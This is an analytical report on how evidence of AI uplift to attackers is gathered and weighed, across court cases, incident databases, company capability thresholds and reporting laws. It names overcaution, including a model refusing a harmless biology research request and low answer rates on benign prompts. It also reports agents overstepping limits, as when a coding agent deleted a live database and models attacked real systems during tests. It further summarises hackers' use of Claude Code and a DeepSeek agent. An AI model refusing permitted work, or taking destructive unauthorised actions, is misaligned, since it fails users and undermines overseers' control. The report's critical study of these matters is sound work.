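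Court records cover an unrepresentative selection of cases. A criminal trial requires a living defendant, and many bombers and gunmen die in their attacks, as Bartkus did. Foreign hackers rarely face trial in American courts. A case about AI also requires a surviving log, so people who use large American companies' models are more likely to appear in the records than people who run a downloaded model at home. A civil suit requires a defendant worth suing. Nobody sues over a conversation in which a chatbot refused and the user gave up, so court records contain almost no cases in which safeguards worked.

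Settlements keep some of the most informative cases from reaching a verdict. Cen and colleagues found that when courts forced companies to disclose evidence, clear flaws in their systems often led to a settlement. The public may never learn what that evidence was. If strong claims settle and weak ones are dismissed, the remaining verdicts will poorly reflect how often AI contributed to harm.

Each side also has reasons to overstate or dismiss the chatbot evidence. A prosecutor with little physical evidence needs to show a motive, and an angry chat log provides one in the defendant's own words. Haney called the first Palisades trial "character assassination", but a defence lawyer has just as much reason to dismiss the logs. Families seeking damages have reason to argue that ChatGPT contributed to the harm, because an imprisoned gunman can't pay them. Most state attorneys general run for election,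 and suing a famous company gets them attention. A defendant might blame a chatbot in the hope of a lighter sentence, and people's accounts of what influenced them are unreliable even when they have nothing to gain.

OpenAI needs to show that ChatGPT made no difference, even though people pay for a chatbot because it gives them something that a search engine doesn't. Its lawyers argue that the answers were available all over the internet. That may be true of the facts in them, but collecting and explaining those facts is a large part of what the company sells.

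## Incident databases and statistics

Incident databases cover hundreds of cases, far more than courts examine, but in much less detail. They mostly collect what companies, governments and journalists have published. They are useful for finding cases and seeing what kinds of attack people report. Their totals are poor evidence that AI is making attackers more dangerous, although people cite them as proof.

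### What "confirmed" confirms

In November 2026, *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026) announced *AI Hacking Incidents*, a database of cyberattacks since 2023 in which attackers used AI or are credibly suspected of using it. The database listed 289 attacks on 17 November. Each entry describes one operation and has one of three evidence grades.

| Grade | Entries | What earns the grade |
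|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 146 | The AI company, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that attackers used AI, and has evidence such as company logs, recovered prompts or malware that calls a language model |
| Strong | 110 | A credible security firm or agency infers AI use from traces, such as code or comments that look like a model's work |
| Suspected | 33 | AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand or the attacker's own claim |

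All three grades are about whether the attacker used AI, which is only the first of the five claims in "AI helped the attacker". A confirmed entry can describe an attack in which the AI achieved nothing. The case of the hacker whose DeepSeek agent failed to break into any system would count as confirmed, because Unit 42 recovered the agent's logs. In one confirmed entry from April 2024, someone tried to impersonate the chief executive of LastPass, a password management company, with a faked voice. Readers can learn from the grade that the voice was fake, but not whether it fooled anyone or whether a human mimic would have done worse.

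Keeping only the confirmed entries doesn't select the cases with the most uplift. If a beginner boasts that a chatbot wrote all of his malware but no log survives, the case would be graded "suspected". If OpenAI's logs show that an experienced gang used ChatGPT to translate one email, the case would be graded "confirmed", even though the gang could have used any translation program.

The database also records how many independent publishers reported each attack. It lists two or more for 57 entries and one for 201, and the other 31 were known only through another incident database. Even if all 57 were graded "confirmed", 89 of the 146 confirmed entries would have no second publisher. This doesn't make them wrong, since the company that runs a model is often the only one with the logs, but "confirmed" then means that a company has stated something outsiders can't check. In 170 entries nobody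 has named the model, so outsiders can't test whether it was capable of the work.

Miessler also compiled an index of 154 freely available programs that let AI models carry out hacking tasks. Only 14 have appeared in reported attacks, and seven are tied to confirmed breaches. These counts are useful for checking news stories that treat each new tool as a new threat, although attackers may be using other tools that nobody has noticed.

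### Why the count more than doubled

The database has 5 entries for 2023, 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. At the same pace, 2026 would end with about 200, two and a half times as many as 2025.

An attack gets into the database only if someone notices the AI, someone publishes a report and the compilers find it. Suppose that the number of attacks, the share that someone noticed and published, and the share of published reports that the compilers found each rose by 30% (an invented figure) between 2025 and 2026. The count would rise from 80 to 80 × 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3, or about 176. So the actual figures are compatible with either a modest or a very large rise in attacks. *AI Hacking Incidents* warns that its counts "show what got noticed and written up".

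Some of the rise is probably due to how the compilers searched. Miessler built the site over a few weeks in autumn 2026, so the compilers collected most of the record in retrospect, and a report from 2023 is harder to find than a recent one.

The count also depends on what companies choose to publish. Eight of the 27 entries for 2024 are groups that OpenAI named in two announcements, one in February with Microsoft and one in October. If OpenAI had not published them, the database might have listed only 19 attacks for that year, even though attackers had done the same things.

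The kind of attack reported is more informative than the total number of reports. Reports describing AI carrying out attack work itself rose from none of 27 in 2024 to 13 of 80 in 2025 and 79 of 177 in 2026. They account for 66 of the 97 additional reports between 2025 and 2026. If people had only become more eager to report AI attacks of every kind, the share of these reports would have stayed about the same.

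The share could still have risen because of changes in what gets reported. AI-written phishing emails were newsworthy in 2024 and hardly are now, while an agent that breaks into a network by itself still makes headlines. But this is unlikely to explain a rise from none to 79 in two years, especially since RAND's retest found that agents had become much better at hacking by April 2026. The figures are fairly good evidence that attackers are handing more of the work to AI. They don't show how many of the attacks would have failed, or never begun, without it.

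### One disclosure and 34 reports

The AI Incident Database is older and broader than Miessler's, and its editors group news reports under the incident they describe. Its *Incident 1263* covers GTG-1002, the espionage campaign in which hackers used Claude Code. The entry lists 34 reports, but all their information about what happened during the campaign comes from Anthropic's disclosure of 13 November 2025, so they don't independently corroborate it.

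Repeating a disclosure adds no evidence that it is true. Suppose Anthropic's announcement is three times as likely if its account of the campaign is true as if it is false. Someone who started at even odds should then put the probability that the account is true at 75%. Another 33 articles based on the announcement would leave that probability at 75%, because journalists would have written them whether or not the account was true. A second investigation with its own evidence and the same likelihood ratio would raise it to 90%.

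Repetition can add errors, though. One of the listed articles, from CyberScoop, says Anthropic claimed the hackers had breached at least 30 organisations, but that was roughly the number they targeted. Another says Claude made thousands of requests per second instead of several. A reader who found either mistake in a few articles might take it for a well-supported fact.

Some of the 34 reports are mainly about experts who doubted Anthropic's account, but they count the same as the others. The report count measures publicity, so a false story could have a high count if it drew enough rebuttals.

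The editors hedged their description with "reportedly" and "allegedly", and they noted that the incident's date is the day Anthropic published its report, about two months after it detected the campaign. When incidents are dated this way, a company that publishes a year's cases in one report can create a spike in a monthly chart, even if few of the incidents happened that month.

A program then classified the incident under "Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale". Espionage is arguably a kind of surveillance, but the scheme has a separate category for cyberattacks, and anyone counting the incidents in that category would miss the best-known AI cyberattack of 2025.

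### Incidents labelled by a program

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an almost entirely automated monitor. A program collects news stories, groups them into events, and classifies each event as an "incident", in which AI has contributed to harm, or a "hazard", in which it plausibly could. The program also writes the summary of each event and the reasons for its classification.

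The OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025) gathers dozens of articles on GTG-1002, and a program labels each one. Three of the articles are not about hacking but about political bias in Claude, a subject on which Anthropic published the same day. The program correctly identified these three as describing no harm, but they remain in the collection. It also detected that one article mentioned sceptical experts and that another called some details disputed, yet it labelled both as incidents. Its explanations repeatedly call the AI's role "pivotal". The program based this causal claim on news reports, with no estimate of what the hackers could have done without Claude.

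The entry on the DeepSeek hacker is worse because it contradicts itself. The OECD summary says the AI-driven attacks enabled data theft, but the explanation underneath says the autonomous attacks failed and the hacker stole the data by hand. The program still classified the event as an AI incident, partly because AI had "lowered the barrier to offensive operations". "Hazard" would have been a much better label, since the agent tried to break in and failed. Anyone who uses the monitor to count harms caused by AI will include this event.

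The monitor also counts statistics as incidents. The OECD's *AI-Enabled Cyberattacks Surge, Slashing Breakout Times to Under 30 Minutes* (2026) is based on an annual report by the security company CrowdStrike, which found that AI-enabled attacks had risen by 89%. The OECD's *AI-Driven Cyber Attacks Surge Globally, Increasing Harm to Organizations* (2026) is based on a 70% rise in weekly attacks of all kinds since 2023, which it attributes to AI and automation. The OECD's *Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI* is based on TeamT5's claim that Chinese groups had doubled their attacks, for which TeamT5 published no baseline.

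One incident in the monitor can therefore cover a single hacker or a year of attacks around the world. Some attacks may be counted twice, once in their own entry and once in a company's annual total. If a company claims that AI attacks are surging and the monitor logs the claim as an incident, the count rises, and someone may then cite the higher count as evidence for the claim, which is circular.

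The monitor still works well as a search tool. It finds stories in many countries and languages within days, which a small team of editors couldn't do. But it is a mistake to treat its labels as findings, and the OECD warns on each page that the content doesn't represent its official views.

### The paper that blamed AI for 80% of ransomware

The ransomware paper that MIT Sloan withdrew shows that a statistic can go wrong in the same way without any automation. In April 2025, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) reported that 80.83% of the ransomware attacks recorded in 2024 came from "threat actors utilizing AI". Two of its four authors worked for the security company Safe Security.

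The definition applies to groups rather than individual attacks. The paper classified eight ransomware gangs as AI users and counted every attack by any of them in 2024, from 815 by LockBit down to 74 by FunkSec. These add up to 2,272 of the 2,811 attacks in the paper's total. All of a gang's attacks would have counted even if it had used a chatbot only once, to polish a ransom note. If the eight gangs had used AI in one out of ten of their attacks, the share of all attacks involving AI would have been about 8%.

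The total of 2,811 attacks is just as odd. Another table in the paper lists attacks by ten gangs, the eight plus Play and Medusa, and their 2024 figures add up to exactly 2,811. The "total recorded ransomware events" therefore appears to leave out every other gang, and the 80.83% appears to be the share of these ten gangs' attacks that the eight carried out. The table's heading describes all ten gangs as "AI associated", which, taken literally, would make the share 100%.

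The paper also gave little evidence that the eight gangs used AI. For four of them, including LockBit, the list cites general advisories from the US government's cybersecurity agency. Elsewhere, the paper gives WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading programs from 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks. Malware has spread by itself for decades without AI, so a definition that includes self-spreading malware would count a great many attacks that didn't use AI.

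The qualification about groups soon disappeared. The paper's own subtitle called the attacks "AI-Driven". Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, wrote that AI had powered 80.83% of the attacks and that the statistic "isn't theoretical". TechRadar's headline, *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI*, gave the remainder instead, which implied that someone had examined those attacks and found no AI in them.

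Security researchers objected in the autumn. Kevin Beaumont, who also criticised Anthropic's report on GTG-1002, said the paper gave no evidence for its claim that almost every major ransomware gang used AI, and that the claim was untrue of many gangs he monitored. He also pointed out that the paper described Emotet as driven by AI, although he said Emotet had been gone for years. Marcus Hutchins said he had burst out laughing at the title and laughed harder at the methods.

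Beaumont's most substantial argument, quoted in *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, is that firms that clean up after attacks keep finding the same ways in, such as stolen passwords and unpatched flaws. That is good evidence that AI had not transformed how gangs got into networks, but it doesn't rule out AI at other stages, such as sorting stolen files or negotiating a ransom, where investigators might see no trace of it.

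MIT Sloan promised a revised version when it took the paper down, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*. According to TechRadar, which had earlier repeated the 80% figure as fact, Michael Siegel told reporters that the main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing and that someone should find a way to measure it. The need for a measure is hard to dispute, but without one, the paper shouldn't have reported AI use to two decimal places.

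*AI Hacking Incidents* has one entry for FunkSec in 2024, while the withdrawn paper counted 74 attacks by the group. The database lists 27 AI-assisted attacks of every kind for that year, and the paper counted 2,272 by ransomware gangs alone. The totals differ because the database counts an operation once if someone has published evidence of AI use, while the paper counted every victim of any gang suspected of using AI.

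### Breach reports in Japan and a warning in Britain

Official breach reports depend less on what journalists find interesting. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate rose from fewer than 7 to about 52. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI.

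An eightfold rise is too large to be ordinary variation, but something other than the number of attacks may have changed. One break-in at a company that stores data for 300 others can produce 300 reports if each of them files its own. Subtracting 300 reports would still leave 530 in 16 days, about five times the spring rate, so it would take more than one such case to explain the rise. Organisations may also have looked harder for intruders after hearing about other breaches, and found some that had been there since the summer.

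One way to test this is to look at breaches that AI can't have caused, such as lost laptops and letters sent to the wrong address. If reports of those also rose sharply in October, organisations had probably become more willing to report. If they stayed flat while break-ins rose eightfold, a real rise in hacking would be much more likely. Even then, AI would be only one possible cause, since a newly discovered flaw in widely used software can lead to many break-ins without AI. The description "thought to involve AI" also doesn't give a number of cases.

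On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people who combined automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

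This describes throughput uplift, and it comes from an agency that sees many attacks and has no security product to sell. It is weaker evidence against capability uplift than it might seem, because a kind of attack the agency has seen before can still be new to the attacker. To tell the two kinds of uplift apart, investigators would need to know who the attackers were and what they had managed before.

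Together, the Japanese figure and the British statement make it likely that AI contributed to more attacks in autumn 2026, but they don't show that cheap AI caused an eightfold rise in hacking. The cause of the large Japanese increase hasn't been established. The British statement gives a plausible one, but it comes from a different country and has no published number to support it. Neither source shows how many of Japan's extra breaches would have happened without AI.

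### Grading the cause separately

Three papers from autumn 2026 suggest ways to keep better records of failures by AI agents, such as an agent that deletes its user's files or attacks a system nobody told it to attack. Their methods were not designed for recording cases where people misuse AI, so they would need adapting.

*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) gives each incident two confidence ratings, one for whether an AI agent performed the actions and one for the explanation of why. It rates the explanation "high" only if there is a controlled comparison or independent corroboration. Of the 16 rows in its table of incidents, 13 have high confidence about the actor, but only one, an academic experiment on pricing, has high confidence about the cause. In one set of incidents it cites, Claude models attacked real systems during tests. Anthropic changed its explanation between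 July and September 2026, but nobody doubted that its models had carried out the attacks.

Lemieux and Abouzeid deliberately excluded misuse directed by people, and they use "cause" to mean the reason for an agent's behaviour. A database of misuse would need a different second rating, for how likely it is that the AI changed the outcome. The DeepSeek hacker's case would then rate high for AI use but low for AI's effect on the thefts. GTG-1002 would also rate high for use, but at most medium for effect, because nobody has compared the campaign with what the same group could do without Claude.

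*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) proposes three levels of sources: first-hand evidence, reputable reporting that names its source, and unverified or AI-generated text. The levels are meant to prevent "source laundering", in which a claim seems verified because a respected name appears next to it. On that scale, the 34 reports on GTG-1002 would amount to one first-hand source and reporting about it. The levels measure how close a source is to the events, not whether it is right, and the first-hand source here is also an interested party.

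Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, go furthest by testing whether the cause named in a report produces the harm. They began by checking 253 records of agent failures against the most detailed source they could find. They corrected 76, usually changing a number, date or model name, and found that two contradicted their sources. In one of the two, a headline had blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

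They then used AI agents to rebuild 96 of the incidents offline, each in two versions that differed only in the alleged cause. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database, reportedly because development and the live site used the same database. In one rebuilt version, running the software's tests affects the live data, while in the other the tests use a temporary copy. Current models wiped the data in about half of the runs of the first version and in none of the 15 runs of the second.

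Across all the replications, five models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs when the alleged cause was present, and in at most 1% when it was absent. Wang and colleagues measure the effect by subtracting the second rate from the first, which is p1 minus p0. Each replication cost $3.28 to build.

Misuse is harder to replicate because researchers have to remove the AI and see what a person does without it. They can restart a model as often as they like, but someone who has already broken into a test network with AI can't try again without it as if for the first time. Researchers would instead need two groups of people with skills like the attacker's, one with AI and one without, which would make the replication a small randomised trial.

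Attacks that an agent carried out mostly by itself are a more promising place to start. Researchers could rebuild the victim's network and attack it with the same kind of agent, then with the ordinary scanning and password-guessing programs that hackers used before agents. If the old programs get in just as often, the agent probably wasn't necessary for the break-in. If they fail every time and the agent succeeds, the case for uplift is much stronger, though a skilled person working by hand might still have broken in.

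## How AI companies decide without proof of harm

An AI company has to decide how to release a model before outsiders have had a chance to misuse it, so it can't rely on evidence of misuse such as attackers' logs or a jury's verdict. It tests the model and compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which its policy requires stronger safeguards. In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its lower threshold for biological weapons, which concerns known types of weapon. In November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which concerns new types.

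### A label that passes from model to model

A model reaches Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them to catastrophic effect. The higher threshold, CB-2, is for models that could replace "one of a small number of world-leading specialists" whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

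Both definitions describe uplift, but Anthropic applies the CB-1 label without having demonstrated any. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, Anthropic acknowledges that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes CB-1. It "conservatively" treats Mythos 5.1 as passing because the model is generally more capable than earlier models it treated the same way.

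AI companies have taken precautions without proof of harm since at least 2025. Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4 (2025) records that the company could not rule out dangerous uplift from that model, and so released it with stricter safeguards. Under a "cannot rule out" standard, a company takes precautions when it is unsure. But if Anthropic was too cautious about one model, it will apply the same label to that model's stronger successors.

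Deciding without proof of harm makes sense for choosing safeguards, but it makes the label Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 poor evidence about an attack. Anthropic would probably have given the model that label whether or not it could help a beginner make a weapon, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

### What Anthropic tested

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model's results differed only modestly from those of the older Mythos 5.1. The Mythos 5.1 results are therefore a good guide to the evidence behind the September decision.

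| Test of Mythos 5.1 | Who built or ran it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology planning tasks | Anthropic with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science | 0.81 and 0.87; Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable |
| Virology questions with images | SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety | 0.58; experts averaged 0.221 |
| Designing DNA that evades suppliers' safety screening | SecureBio | Met all the criteria for 1 of 10 pathogens |
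| Attack planning with expert testers | Panels of specialists | Biologists' median uplift score was 2 out of 4 |
| Attack planning with Anthropic's science fellows | Anthropic | Plans rated marginally feasible |
| Defending a crop against an engineered disease | Frontier Design Group, with independent graders | Graders could not reliably tell generalists' plans from specialists' |

The model scored more than two and a half times as high as the experts on the image questions, which is good evidence that it knows a lot of virology. The DNA test is much weaker evidence. Anthropic doubts that a high score means the designs would work in a laboratory, and it plans to drop the test.

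None of the tests compares people using the model with similar people working without it. Anthropic lists such comparisons, called uplift trials, among its methods, but says it may omit them for models that do not advance the frontier. In the crop exercise every team had the model, so the result shows that generalists with AI can nearly match specialists with AI. It does not show how far apart the two groups would have been without it. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but people are often wrong about how much AI helped them.

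The expert testers scored "uplift" from 0 to 4, where 0 means nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search and 4 means rare insights worthy of a world-leading expert. Each tester therefore had to imagine what someone could do without the model. They imagined this differently. Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. With so few testers, replacing one person could change the result.

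The scores may also be too high for the beginners whom CB-1 describes. The model made scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, and some of its dose figures were guesses. Testers who knew how to challenge it caught more of these mistakes, while others included them in their plans. A beginner could therefore fail by following advice that an expert could find quite useful.

Most of this testing used a version of the model with its safeguards removed, which is the right way to measure what the model could do for someone who bypassed them. That version still refused or underperformed on a small share of tasks, so some results may understate the model's ability.

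Anthropic doesn't cite real misuse among the reasons for its decision on Opus 5.5. It lists threat intelligence, meaning information about real attackers, among the safeguards instead. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development*. That is a reason to take the threat seriously, but "could support" describes a possible use of the help and doesn't establish that the scientists made more progress than they would have without Claude. Working scientists may also know far more than the people CB-1 is about.

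### The judgement on Mythos 5.2

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who regularly reviews Anthropic's system cards, quotes some of the evidence for the November decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). In one exercise, participants had 16 hours to work on a scenario about either rare earths or viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the reports written with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for reports written with Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model.

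The graders' estimate implies that the teams worked about 7.5 times as fast with AI, assuming an eight-hour working day. But nobody timed a team working without AI, and a bad plan can take longer to reproduce than a good one if it is longer. No report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

Even a measured saving of 13 days would be throughput uplift, whereas CB-2 depends on whether the model can replace a rare specialist. The model's errors are more relevant to that question. It cited research only superficially related to the problem and overestimated how original its small changes to existing work were, so a team relying on it would still need someone who could spot these errors.

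Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2, because it was only a modest improvement over earlier models and seemed unlikely to have made the difference. He rejected Anthropic's conclusion about a separate threshold for AI research. He also described such assessments as "a function of vibes" and asked what higher number would have triggered CB-2.

He also doubted that this method would catch a sudden change in advance. He expects someone to eventually find a way to overcome the models' characteristic failures. That could happen after release, through better tools or a second model that checks the first one's work, and a test finished before release would miss it. Results changed quickly on RAND's hacking challenges, where almost nobody completed the harder ones with a 2025 chatbot but an AI agent solved them all a few months later. His doubt is a good reason to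 repeat the tests after release, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic got the November decision wrong.

The threshold has changed too. An earlier version of CB-2 was about assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes to Anthropic's policy. Anthropic calls the new wording a clarification, but the new test looks harder to meet, because a model can greatly assist a team of experts without replacing a world-leading team.

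A model below the CB-2 threshold can still give experts dangerous help. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was below the threshold, but acknowledged that this was "a much less clear judgment" than before. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

Anthropic restricted dual-use biology, meaning research that could serve either medicine or weapons, on Mythos 5.1 even though it had judged that model to be below the CB-2 threshold. It also gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded safeguards as its Fable models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while biomedical organisations can apply for access to Mythos.

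### Similar tests at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also define their thresholds by uplift and have acted before showing that a model provides it. Under the framework OpenAI adopted in April 2025, a model has "High" biological capability if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. This baseline makes uplift look larger than a comparison with today's rival chatbots would, but it stops a company from arguing that its model adds nothing because its competitors' models are just as dangerous.

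In July 2025 OpenAI applied the High safeguards to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could carry out tasks on the web. It acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm. So although the written test requires uplift, a serious possibility of uplift was enough for OpenAI to apply the safeguards.

Google DeepMind's framework at that time set its first biological threshold at a "substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event". The company also set a lower alert level to warn it before a model reached the threshold. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert level in August 2025. Google DeepMind could not yet tell whether the model had also reached the threshold, so it added safeguards as a precaution. Setting an alert level before seeing the results is more orderly than deciding afterwards how much doubt is too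 much.

OpenAI's newer tests focus on what a model can do by itself. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one that uses 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model has to estimate how likely each experiment is to support a given hypothesis. In another test, it has to invent new methods in computational biology. A third, by Sequitur Research, measures how much of a simulated laboratory procedure the model can carry out.

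OpenAI calls the first two exploratory, and none of the three measures what a person gains from using the model. They could still become more relevant to uplift as models do more of the work, because a beginner's lack of skill would matter much less if a model could run a whole procedure alone. But a simulation leaves out much of what goes wrong in a real laboratory.

### Why doubt can be enough

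A company can reasonably add safeguards on evidence far too weak to show that AI helped an attacker. How probable the danger has to be depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose that leaving a dangerous model unrestricted would do 50 times as much harm as needless restrictions on biology. The company should then restrict the model if the probability that it is dangerous is above 1/(1 + 50), or about 2%. An investigator needs a probability above 50% to say that AI probably made the difference in a particular attack.

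The same evidence can therefore justify a safeguard without supporting an accusation that AI helped someone do harm. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear uplift from mid-2025 models, but it could not rule out that AI had doubled novices' chances of success. Given that result, a company that acts only on demonstrated uplift would have done nothing, while a company that requires danger to be ruled out would have added safeguards.

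No test can reduce the probability of danger to zero, so "cannot rule out," taken literally, would justify restricting any tool, even a harmless one. Companies could instead specify how large an effect they want to rule out and with what confidence, then run a trial large enough to test for it.

The calculation also changes if an attacker can easily switch to another model. Suppose attackers switch so often that the safeguards prevent only a tenth of the expected harm. The loss that the company can prevent then falls from 50 to 5, and its threshold for acting rises to 1/(1 + 5), or about 17%. (These figures are invented.) This argument for a higher threshold is weakest for the most capable model on the market, because an attacker who leaves it has to use a less capable one.

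### What the caution costs

Some of the people who lose access are researchers with harmless questions. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a small test with a prompt from Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist. He wanted a report on a method that removes human DNA from patients' samples to make infections easier to identify. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Four models that anyone can download all answered. The best answers scored 85% for quality, and one of them cost five cents.

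This one question can't show how often Opus 5.5 refuses. SecureBio, which works on preventing biological threats, has a broader test called BioTIER, with 542 prompts written by specialists and sorted by risk. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts rose from about 37% to 57% in early November. Before the change, the model failed to answer most of the harmless prompts.

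Anthropic had already decided that some of its filters were too strict. According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), the company cut the number of biology requests that Claude Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, while still blocking areas such as virology and toxicology. Companies can loosen filters later, which is another argument for starting with strict ones. But a researcher who has moved to a different model may not come back to check whether the filters have changed.

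### Companies that mark their own work

Anthropic chooses the tests, decides which results are notable, interprets them and writes the threshold. It also earns money from releasing the model. A company in that position could avoid finding that a model has crossed a threshold by choosing more lenient tests, explaining away a high score or redefining the threshold. This can happen without dishonesty, because when the evidence mixes scores and expert opinions, people have plenty of room to prefer the convenient reading.

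Outside specialists built and graded several of Anthropic's tests, which makes it harder to distort an individual result, but they did not make the final decision. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) also reports that external evaluators, including Frontier Design and METR, tested the model before release.

In one example of such access, METR had ten business days to test Opus 5.5 and received no payment (METR, 2026). METR wrote the first draft of its summary, Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version. The evaluators respond to the charge that companies assess their own models by saying that someone else can run separate tests and refuse to approve a misleading summary. Publishing the terms lets readers judge how independent the work was.

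METR studied whether Opus 5.5 would speed up AI research. It did not examine biological weapons, and it states that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. METR's testing is therefore no evidence for the CB-1 or CB-2 decisions. An evaluator checking those decisions would need biologists, more time and the version of the model without safeguards.

Outsiders need a company's cooperation to test what its model can do without safeguards, because only the company can supply that version. Once a model is public, anyone can measure which questions it refuses, as SecureBio does, without the company's permission. But when a model refuses, the tester learns little about what it could have told someone who got past the safeguards.

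### What STREAM asks companies to disclose

Readers without access to a model depend on what the company publishes. STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in August 2025, lists what a company should report about a test of a model's chemical or biological capabilities. The company should explain which threat the test is relevant to, how the testers built and graded it, which version of the model they used, and how they tried to get its best performance. It should also report the model's results and people's results on the same test, and explain how it reached its conclusion.

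The most important item for judging uplift is the human baseline, meaning how well people do without the model. A reader needs to know who those people were, how many took part, and what tools and time they had. Anthropic's baseline on the virology questions, an average of 0.221, comes from experts, so it is the wrong comparison if the worry is about beginners. A beginner with a search engine might score much lower, and the gain from using the model would then be larger than the expert comparison suggests.

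STREAM's first version concentrates on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. A company could follow it closely and still not measure what a person can do with and without the model. The standard would still make companies' reasoning easier to challenge, because they would have to state what evidence would have changed their conclusions. Anthropic gives a score of 0.80 for its virology tasks, but Mowshowitz was still asking for the number for CB-2.

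## How laws and governments treat the evidence

STREAM is voluntary, but some reporting is mandatory. Lawmakers in California, New York and Europe have drawn up rules on which harmful incidents AI companies should report to the authorities. The rules differ on how sure a company must be that its model contributed to the harm, and none requires proof that the harm would not have happened without AI. In June 2026, the US government also forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, based on evidence it did not share.

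### What counts as an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires developers of the largest AI models to report "critical safety incidents". Some of these involve stolen models or models that deceive their developers. When a person misuses a model, the harm has to be enormous before the law applies: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage to property, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

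- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost identical definitions. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

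The European AI Office's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers much smaller harms from general-purpose AI (GPAI), and a single death can qualify. Companies can follow the code to comply with the European Union's AI Act, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they may comply by other means. The European Commission could begin enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026.

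| | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Same as California | A death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a breach of fundamental rights; a serious cybersecurity breach; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Causal link | The model "materially" contributed | Same as California | The model's involvement led to the harm, "directly or indirectly" |
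| Degree of belief | The company has discovered an incident | The company has determined that an incident occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief | The company has established the link or suspects it "with reasonable likelihood" |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other harms |
| Who gets the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |

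"Materially contribute" is probably easier to prove than but-for causation, because something can contribute to a harm that would have happened anyway. But the California law also includes a kind of counterfactual test, because it excludes risks from information that the public could get "in a substantially similar form" without a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). A company might therefore not have to report an incident in California if the information was public, which is OpenAI's standard reply.

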